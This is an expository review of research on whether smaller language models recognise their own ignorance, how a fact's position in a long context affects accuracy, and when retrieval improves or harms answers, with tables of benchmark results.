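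Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.9. If 30% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If a larger version also always states 0.9 but gets 80% right, its error is only 0.1. However, the larger version's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both versions give every answer the same confidence, so both have an AUROC of 0.5.

Shen's results for Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge come close to this invented case:

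| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
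| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, calibration error fell by a factor of ten while AUROC stayed at about chance.

The rescaled column shows that an operator can correct a model's stated confidence with only a small set of graded questions. Shen used 200 to fit a formula, known as Platt scaling, that converts each stated confidence into a more realistic one. For the 1B Gemma model, this cut the calibration error from 0.69 to 0.03. The formula keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. After rescaling, the model's confidence is close to 25% on almost every answer, which matches its overall accuracy well but doesn't help an operator choose which answers to keep.

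A simpler correction, temperature scaling, fails on the weakest models because it can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. It divides the log-odds of the stated confidence, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), by a positive number *T*. Confidences above 0.5 have positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division. If a model always states more than 0.5 and is right 25.5% of the time, temperature scaling can't reduce its calibration error below about 0.245. The 1B Gemma model reached 0.26 this way.

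Small models are worse calibrated when they state their confidence as a number, but mainly because they are wrong more often. Correcting this requires graded questions similar to those the model will face, because the cut-offs Shen chose on one test did not transfer to the other.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The discrimination results support the claim better, at least among the smallest models. In Shen's study, all four models below 2 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53 on both TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, while Qwen2.5 14B reached 0.66 and 0.63. The trend is uneven, since Gemma 3 12B scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA but only 0.51 on ARC-Challenge.

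Even the better scores are low for practical use. Shen calculated which models could pass their least confident cases to a person and answer the rest themselves, with 95% assurance that no more than 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified, and none did at a limit of 10%. Qwen2.5 14B qualified on ARC-Challenge while answering 99.8% of the questions, so it passed because it was accurate, and its confidence hardly helped. Its confidence mattered more on TruthfulQA, where it answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% across all the questions.

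Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, extended the Qwen2.5 comparison to 72 billion parameters. Hu tested whether a model can tell when to resist other models that disagree with it, which requires knowing whether its first answer was right. Hu measured this with the best of several signals, including answer-token probabilities and stated confidence. AUROC rose from near chance at 1.5B to 0.78 at 7B, but a further tenfold increase in size brought no clear improvement. It stayed between 0.73 and 0.83 up to 32B, and at 72B it was 0.81 on ARC-Challenge and 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

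Each of these figures comes from only 200 questions. If the larger models were about as accurate on ARC-Challenge as Shen's 14B model, each would have had fewer than 20 wrong answers to rank, and differences of a few hundredths would be indistinguishable from chance. The jump between 1.5B and 7B is too large to dismiss as chance.

For Qwen2.5 7B, Hu's 0.78 is also well above the 0.58 that Shen measured on both tests. The two studies used different prompts and software, but the most likely reason for the gap is that token probabilities contain information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. If so, some of small models' apparent failure to recognise their own ignorance is an inability to express their uncertainty as a number.

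### A 3B model against GPT-4.1

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) most directly challenges the claim that smaller models are worse at recognising their own ignorance. It compares five models, from Ministral 3 3B to GPT-4.1, on three sets of questions, using nine ways to score confidence. Some use the probability of the answer itself, while others ask the model to judge the answer. In one example, GPT-4.1 gave four answers to the question of which US state produces the most peaches. When asked whether each answer was factual, it gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.98 for the three that correctly named California and 0.42 for the one that named Georgia.

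The table gives results for MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The accuracy figures belong to each model's best method.

| Model | Accuracy | Best AUROC of nine methods | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.1% | 0.670 | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 41.0% | 0.743 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.4% | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.5% | 0.696 | 0.669 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 18.9% | 0.736 | 0.652 |

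Ministral was less than half as accurate as GPT-4.1, but its confidence ranked its answers better. Its best score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, was also the highest of any model's, at 0.72 against 0.62 for GPT-4.1. It came last on TruthfulQA, with 0.62 against 0.69–0.73 for the others. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, is largely independent of size.

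Their comparison favours this conclusion in a few ways. They picked the best of nine methods after seeing the results, which raises every model's score and can hide differences between models. Scores can depend heavily on the method used. For gpt-oss-120B, P(True) was no better than a coin toss, while the probability of its answer gave it the highest score in the table. The five models also come from five families, so size is only one of many differences between them. The prompt for producing answers had a place for the question but not for the exam's answer options. Questions that begin "which of the following" make little sense without those options, so a model can get them wrong for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

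If a weak model's mistakes are easier to spot, it can match a strong model's AUROC with less skill at recognising its own errors. For example, a 3B model might name a drug from the wrong class, where GPT-4.1 would name a close relative of the right one. Equal scores therefore don't show that the two models have equal self-knowledge, but they do show that an operator can get a usable signal from a 3B model about its own answers, which matters more for deployment.

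Larger models also show no advantage on rarer facts. In the Arabic and English fact map, the probe that predicted failure did slightly worse for Gemma 4 31B than for the 12B version. Even the smallest Bielik model had a nearly perfect signal of whether a name was familiar, but not of whether its answer was accurate.

### A very small model that declines

Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of 8% on AA-Omniscience v1.1. MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. These results would be very strange if small models were unable to recognise their own ignorance.

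Part of the explanation is that the rate doesn't penalise declining. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives the accuracy and hallucination rate of several small models on the public part of the test, from which the other columns here follow:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share right, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 86.4% | 7% | 52% |
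| MiniCPM5 2B | 9.1% | 14.1% | 76.7% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.8% | 25.2% | 65.0% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.2% | 41.2% | 45.7% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.7% | 72.8% | 11.5% | 86% | 18% |

LFM3 answers about one question in fourteen correctly, the lowest accuracy in the table. Its net score is 0.5, barely above the zero it would get for declining every question. The public questions seem to be a fair sample, since Artificial Analysis found that models' net scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

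But the last column suggests that LFM3 doesn't decline questions at random. It is right on 52% of the questions it answers. If it chose those questions at random, it could get about 52% right by answering the whole test. That would be extraordinary for a model this size, when the best in the table gets 16%. LFM3 must therefore be picking questions it has a better chance of getting right. It may do this partly by recognising easy kinds of question, as the P(IK) experiment with two models would suggest, but this caution is still useful.

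### Training matters more than size

Two earlier models from the same company help separate the effect of size from that of training. LFM2-8B-A1B and its successor, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, both have 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 93% in the first model to 37% in the second, while accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%.

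Liquid AI credits the change to a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for abstaining when its knowledge is unreliable. The newer model was also pretrained on three times as much text and generates reasoning before it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the abstention training. But more text and reasoning would usually raise accuracy, which hardly changed, so the abstention training is the likelier cause.

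Other models in the same comparison show no steady effect of size. Three Gemma 4 models had hallucination rates of 85% at 5 billion parameters, 64% at 8 billion and 89% at 26 billion. The rates also depend on the test conditions: the 8-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4 E4B, has a rate of 28% in Liquid AI's later table.

The largest models differ just as much in how readily they decline to answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test about Arctic science, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%, Claude models on 36–49% and Gemini models on about 6%. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, leaving no right answer, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how readily each one declines in general, and has little connection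 to whether a right answer was available.

### When knowing more makes declining harder

Some evidence suggests that larger models are worse at recognising their own ignorance. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families avoided questions less often than smaller ones, and gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. But the larger models had often also had more training to follow instructions, which could have made them more likely to answer.

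*AbstentionBench* similarly reports that more accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining on questions they couldn't answer because of their training cutoff. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models tended to answer wrongly when a supplied passage held too little information, while small ones declined or erred even when it held enough.

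OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. It gave the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline, but one that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

Suppose a model should answer a question when its answer would be correct and decline otherwise. A model that could answer 7% of the questions correctly would make the right decision 93% of the time by always declining, and one that could answer 90% would make the right decision 90% of the time by always answering. A model that could answer 50% would be right only half the time with either policy, so it needs a signal about each question to do better. Deciding when to answer is therefore hardest for a model that can answer about half the questions. Increasing a model's size can move it toward or away from that midpoint, depending on how rare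 the facts are.

Within a model family, larger models can still be better at recognising when they can't answer a question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests models on questions about a robot's surroundings, some of which can't be answered from what the robot has seen. Larger Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models recognised more of the unanswerable questions than smaller ones in the same family, but the pattern didn't hold between families. Because these questions depend on interpreting images, the gain may come from better vision and reasoning rather than a better ability to recognise gaps in stored facts.

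### Which version of the claim survives

The evidence best supports the narrow claim that chat models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters can't give a useful confidence figure when asked. Above that size, larger models in some families are somewhat better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but there is no reliable trend across families. Smaller models aren't always worse at declining to answer, because a 1.7B model with suitable training can abstain far more often, and apparently more selectively, than an ordinary 9B model.

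None of the chat-model comparisons tests models that differ only in size on facts of known rarity. The questions in ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA are mostly about familiar things, and AA-Omniscience compares models with very different training. A better test would use models of different sizes from one family, give them all the same abstention training, and group the questions by how many training documents support the answer. All the models should also judge the same set of answers, because a model that judges its own has an advantage if its mistakes are obvious.

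Even if such a test found no difference, small models would need closer supervision. Suppose two models have equally good discrimination, and a confidence cut-off withholds 70% of each model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. A small model that gets 20 of 100 questions right would show 14 right answers and 24 wrong ones. A large model that gets 80 right would show 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 90% of the answers shown by the large model would be right, compared with 37% for the small one, so the small model would need much better discrimination to be equally safe.

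## Does it matter where in a long context a fact stands?

Supplying a fact in the prompt makes a correct answer more likely, but Gu and colleagues found that irrelevant documents between the fact and the question reduce this gain. Their prompts held at most five documents. People now paste whole books into a model's context (the text it can draw on when answering), and some models accept more than a million tokens. Supplying a fact isn't enough if the model fails to use it because of where it stands in the context.

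### One answer among twenty passages

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made this worry widely known with an experiment in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 queries from Natural Questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They mixed that passage with others that a search system ranked as most relevant to the query but that contained no accepted answer. Then they changed only the position of the answer passage, so any change in accuracy had to come from that. With 20 passages, the prompt was only about 3,000 tokens long.

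| Model | No passages | Answer passage only | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

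GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points when the answer passage moved from first to tenth and recovered by 9 points when it moved to the end, so a plot of accuracy against position forms a lopsided U. When the passage was tenth or fifteenth, the model was slightly less accurate than with no passages at all. A version with a longer context window, tested with 30 passages, scored below its no-passage result of 56.0% at all five inner positions tested, with a low of 50.5%.

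That comparison is slightly biased against the passages, because the prompt that included them told the model to answer using only the search results. A model that missed the right passage was supposed to set aside what it remembered, but without passages it could answer from its weights. None of the other three models fell below its no-passage score.

For two of the models, position mattered less than having to find the answer passage among others. With 19 other passages present, Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 16 points even when the answer passage was in the best position, and by only another 4 when it was in the worst. MPT's accuracy fell by 26 points and then by another 4 or 5.

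Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for the U-shaped curve. Models might treat search results as ranked by relevance, so the researchers shuffled the other passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The curve flattened slightly but kept its shape. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which makes the right passage easier to spot, raised accuracy at every position, but accuracy still dipped in the middle. Training on instructions, which usually come at the start of a prompt, wasn't the cause either, because MPT's base model had the same U-shape, with a larger gap between its best and worst positions.

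They also removed almost all the language from the task. The prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random codes, and the model had to return the code paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, while the longer-window GPT-3.5 fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was at the worst position in the list. Putting the request before the list as well as after it raised GPT-3.5 to 100%. The same change hardly affected results when models answered questions from passages, so models seem to fail at the two tasks for partly different reasons.

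### Why the two ends have an advantage

Most language models use causal attention, so each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the effect of this before any training. The model's weights are then random, so each token on average attends equally to itself and every earlier token. In a four-token prompt, for example, the model predicts the next word from its activations at the fourth token, where each of the four tokens receives on average a quarter of the attention.

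1. In the first layer, the fourth token averages all four tokens, and each contributes 25%.
2. In the second layer, it averages four results that are already averages. Token 1 went into all of them, but token 4 went only into its own. Token 1's share rises to 52%, and token 4's falls to 6%.
3. Real networks also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to what a token already carries instead of replacing it. If every layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from the average, token 4's share after two layers is 39% and token 1's is 26%. The two tokens between them have 19% and 16%.

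Causal attention therefore favours the start, residual connections favour the end, and the middle gets neither advantage. Extra layers strengthen the first effect. In a long prompt without residual connections, a token that stands a fraction *x* of the way through has this much influence after *H* layers, where 1 is an equal share:

influence = (ln 1/*x*)<sup>*H*−1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, every token has an equal share of influence. With 24 layers and no residual connections, a token halfway through would have about 10<sup>−26</sup> of an equal share, which would make the middle of any prompt useless. Residual connections restore most of the lost influence because they let information skip some layers and pass through the averaging in others.

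To check the theory, Chowdhury took an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, and calculated how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would affect the output at the last token. Influence formed a U across the token positions, with the highest value about 100 times the lowest. The curve was almost the same without rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order that rotates the vectors that attention compares. Many researchers had blamed this encoding for the dip because it tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. Untrained GPT-2 models, which mark word order differently, also had a U-shaped curve.

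In the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B, the U-shaped curve remained, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew to about 1,000. Sharp spikes also appeared at the boundaries between documents, so the model had learned to respond to some positions in the middle of the context.

### What an untrained network can't tell us

Chowdhury measures influence, which is how much the output responds to a change at each position, averaged over many texts, and does not claim that it is the same as accuracy. To answer a question, a trained model has to respond strongly to one passage, wherever that passage is. The model learns in training which tokens to attend to, and the equations leave out this selection of tokens because it has no effect in an untrained network.

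Architecture alone doesn't determine how accuracy varies with a fact's position. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better only with facts near the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did better with facts near either end. All three have causal attention and residual connections. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, causal attention can amplify early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither alone guarantees a U-shaped curve. Whether one appears also depends on the trained weights, the data and how the model reads out its answer.

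If causal attention causes the advantage at the start of a prompt, models without it should lack that advantage. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose tokens can attend in both directions, found the answer at every position in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer prompts, it did best when the answer was near the end and had no advantage at the start, as expected. However, each position had only 30 examples, and an older result conflicts with this one. Flan-UL2 also reads its input in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position in prompts no longer than those it had trained on, but in longer prompts it was more accurate when the answer was at the start or end than in the middle.

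Both models became sensitive to position once prompts were much longer than those they had trained on, which suggests that training matters at least as much as architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes this sensitivity to training data that rarely requires a model to use the middle of a long text. Its remedy was to train Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens, located anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Changing only the data in this way largely removed the model's sensitivity to position.

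### The same test on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test on recent models in four languages. They used 500 questions per language from a different collection, MLQA, and put the answer document in the same five positions. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, with thinking turned off.

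| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten questions out of 500, roughly a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap in 2023. The gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so even a model unaffected by position would have a gap above zero. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was an extreme case. Claude 1.3's gap was only 4 points that year, so comparing the two OpenAI models exaggerates how much the field has improved.

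Within the Qwen3 family, a fact's position matters less in larger models, and the improvement is clearest between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The gaps between positions are larger on average outside English, and even DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic. Li and colleagues conclude that position has almost no effect on models that think before answering.

The smallest model is also very sensitive to the order of the options in multiple-choice tests. With five answer-only examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. When the five examples also showed the reasoning, its largest gap between positions was 5.5 points. Some of small models' weakness on such tests may therefore come from the layout of the questions.

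### Towards a million tokens

Twenty short documents fill only a tiny part of a modern context window. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the fact was near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better when the fact was in the middle than when it was at the start, so accuracy no longer followed a U-shaped curve.

*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) tested much longer contexts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts 1,048,576 tokens. McKinnon, who works at Google, spread 20 invented pieces of dialogue evenly through the script of the television series *Friends*. In one, Joey says he has signed up for banjo lessons. McKinnon then asked the model 26 questions about the invented dialogue, such as which instrument Joey had signed up to learn, with thinking turned off. The model answered all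 26 correctly at each of seven context lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of the window. It could not answer them when the dialogue was left out, so it must have found the answers in the script.

This is good evidence against a large dip, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If a third of the questions concern the middle third of the script, there are about nine of them at each length. A model with a true accuracy of 72% would get all nine right about one time in twenty. Seven perfect rounds make such a low accuracy much less likely, although they reuse the same questions. McKinnon also asked all 26 questions in one prompt and included no competing facts, such as a second character who takes up the banjo.

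*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) has so far tested only models of about one million parameters, on sequences of 96 to 768 tokens, far short of the million tokens in its title. For the plain model, the recency gap (recall in the last quarter of the context minus recall in the first) was −11 points at 96 tokens, the length it had trained on, and +15 at 768. This reversal is suggestive at best, because the gap at 96 tokens varied by 16 points between training runs, and recall was never far above the 25% that a model could get by repeating any value in the sequence.

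Rizwan and colleagues have also set criteria for a later test of Kimi K3 at up to a million tokens. They will count the position problem as solved if the gap in accuracy between positions stays within 5 points, and as unsolved if it exceeds 15. Results from older designs may not apply to Kimi K3, because most of its attention layers are replaced with layers that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

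### When the question moves

The most dramatic recent drops come from a test that moves the question and contains no separate fact to find. In Context Rot Evaluation, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school maths problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle. They filled the rest with one of three things: other maths problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems for each combination. These are the scores at 64,000 tokens among solved problems:

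| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 98% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |

The fall from 96% to 8%, far larger than any in the passage tests, seems to have happened mostly because the models solved the wrong problem. Among the five models in the first round of testing, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. With unrelated prose as filler, three of those five stayed within 4 points of their end-position score at every length. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when the filler was solved maths problems, but none when it was news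 articles.

Unsolved problems were the filler that hurt accuracy most. They lowered scores in all nine models, including the four newer ones, which lost 16 to 56 points. A prompt full of unanswered questions gives a model many it could answer, and the one nearest the end is a natural choice. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought every model back to within 4 points of its usual score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "positional sensitivity" may be too broad a name for what could be interference from similar questions.

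Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, because it lost about 30 points at 64,000 tokens even when the surrounding text was unrelated prose. For the stronger models, putting the question last is the sensible precaution. The test provides little evidence about whether they would overlook a fact in the middle when the question is at the end.

### Old evidence and middle evidence

Long records of a person's activity are a more realistic test, because facts in them recur and change. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 simulated users built from pooled, anonymised social-media records, with histories of about 400,000 tokens each. All eight systems tested did worst when the distance between the question and the earliest evidence for its answer was in the middle of the range.

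They warn that this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of position. An interest that first appears early in a history has more chances to come up again, so the oldest evidence is often the most repeated. That repetition alone could produce the left side of a U-shaped curve.

A further reason for doubt is that only two of the eight systems read the whole history. The other six searched it or relied on stored notes that cut the text for each question to a few thousand tokens, and they had the dip too. A fact in the middle of the history need not be in the middle of what those systems read. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeatedly rewriting the notes creates a similar problem. When they raised the limit on the notes from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the share of facts that survived rose from 63% to 91%, but a dip of 7–10% remained.

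### Length and wording

A long prompt can lower accuracy even if the fact stays in the best place, and Liu and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two effects. These figures are for the longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Passages in the prompt | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
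| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

Tripling the number of passages lowered accuracy by 10 points when the fact was in the middle, by 3 or 4 points when it was at the start, and not at all when it was at the end. So in this model, the harm from extra length depended mostly on where the fact was, which an average over all positions would not show.

In newer models, accuracy can fall as the context grows, even when the fact's position hardly matters. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the supporting evidence are right. With a single fact to find in a million characters of text, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100%, GPT-5 94% and GPT-4.1 81%. Even strong models lost more accuracy when they had to combine several pieces of evidence. *Needle Threading* (2024), which tested models on strings of random codes, found that context length mattered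 far more than the number of items to retrieve, and several models' accuracy fell below 20% near their context limits. The company Chroma has popularised the name "context rot" for this kind of decline.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model finds a fact, separately from where the fact stands. McKinnon's question about the instrument Joey signed up to learn repeats several words from the inserted dialogue, so a model can find the passage by matching them. A question about which of the friends was taking up music would give it fewer words to match. Modarressi and colleagues designed NoLiMa, a benchmark published in 2025, to test long contexts without such literal matches. McKinnon used no paraphrased questions, so the perfect score applies only to easier questions that repeat words from the text.

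Clues in the surrounding text can raise scores in the middle of a document and reverse the usual pattern. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, found that models did worse in the middle when the task involved single words or whole paragraphs, but most did best there when they had to restore a missing sentence. Further analysis suggested that, in the sentence task, models relied on repeated words and simple connecting phrases and made little use of the sentence's role in its paragraph.

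## Does retrieval close the gap or reopen it?

The position tests all put the right passage in the prompt. In ordinary use, the model or the software around it must first decide to search, and the search must find the right page among millions. When both steps succeed, even a small model can answer questions about very obscure subjects, but a failed search can return text that leads the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

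### What one paragraph changes

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured how much search helps models answer questions about more and less popular subjects. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by fitting facts from the public database Wikidata into 16 templates, such as one that asks who directed a given film. They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page and tested ten models, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters and the two largest both versions of GPT-3.

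GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly from memory, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, about 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the difference shrank to 3 points, with GPT-3 at 19% and GPT-NeoX at 16%. A model with 6 billion parameters got 15%. Some of these right answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's nationality or a town's country from the name.

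The researchers then searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for each question and put the top paragraph in the prompt. With Contriever, a neural search system, the newer GPT-3 gained 7 percentage points overall, mainly on questions about less popular subjects. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the added paragraph. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters using Contriever's paragraphs beat GPT-3 without retrieval.

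The net gain of 7 points combines a larger gain with a substantial loss:

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Paragraphs that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with it | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without it | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

These figures also show how much accuracy depends on the search. For about 42 of every 100 questions, the paragraph contained the answer, and GPT-3 got 35 of them right, up from 21 without the paragraph. GPT-3 could answer about 13 of the other 58 from memory, but being given a paragraph without the answer made it lose about two-thirds of those 13. It kept only 4 and got 2 others right.

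### Searching only for the obscure

Because retrieved paragraphs improved accuracy on obscure subjects but lowered it on famous ones, Mallen and colleagues tried searching only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, a method they called adaptive retrieval. For each type of question, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions.

The best version used both Contriever and GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage before answering. It reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question the same way. A perfect choice between GPT-3's two answers to each question in the table would score 24 + 17 + 10 = 51%.

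The rule also cut the cost of running GPT-3 on PopQA by about half. With BM25, which searches by matching words, the rule triggered a search for only 40% of questions. On EntityQuestions, a set with few popular subjects, it cut the cost by about 15% at the same accuracy. Smaller models gained little from the rule, because they answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that the best thresholds triggered a search almost every time.

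PopQA suits this rule unusually well because every question names one subject with a known Wikipedia page, so a program can look up its page views. Many real questions name no subject, or name several. Page views also don't measure how obscure the requested fact is. For example, GPT-4 made a mistake about the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, which is an obscure fact about a famous place. A popularity threshold would have had the model answer that question from memory instead of retrieving.

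### What current search tools achieve

On short questions, search has since closed most of the gap. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. GPT-5 scored 41.4% without search, at its low thinking setting, in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score.

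SimpleQA questions each have a single short answer that is documented on the web, which is the easiest case for a search tool. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives lower scores on a separate test that requires models to use a search tool:

| Model | Parametric test (closed-book) | Search test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
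| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the benefit of searching. The order of the models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 7 points ahead of GPT-5 on the closed-book test but 14 points behind it on the search test. Using a search tool well therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from remembering facts, and a developer can't assume that a model with good recall will also search well.

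These are overall scores, so they don't show whether accuracy is still lower on the rarest facts, as it was for nanochat even when Gu and colleagues supplied the right passage.

### Deciding to search

A search is worthwhile if it makes a right answer more likely. Let *p* be the chance that the model is right from memory, and *r* the chance that the search returns a passage with the answer. Let *a* be the model's accuracy when the passage contains the answer, and *k* the chance that it keeps a right answer when the passage doesn't. Leaving out lucky corrections, searching is the better choice when

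*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *k* × *p* > *p*

which is the same as

*p* < *ra* / (1 − (1 − *r*)*k*)

The GPT-3 results give *r* = 0.42, *a* = 0.84 and *k* = 0.32, so the model should search when its chance of being right from memory is below about 43%. If the search found the answer 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the cut-off would rise to about 78%. These figures are rough, since *r* and *a* also vary with popularity, but they show that a better search engine makes the decision easier. A needless search is risky when the search engine is poor, but a system with a very good one can search nearly every time and lose little accuracy. It will still be slower. Adding the fetched text almost doubled the response time of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

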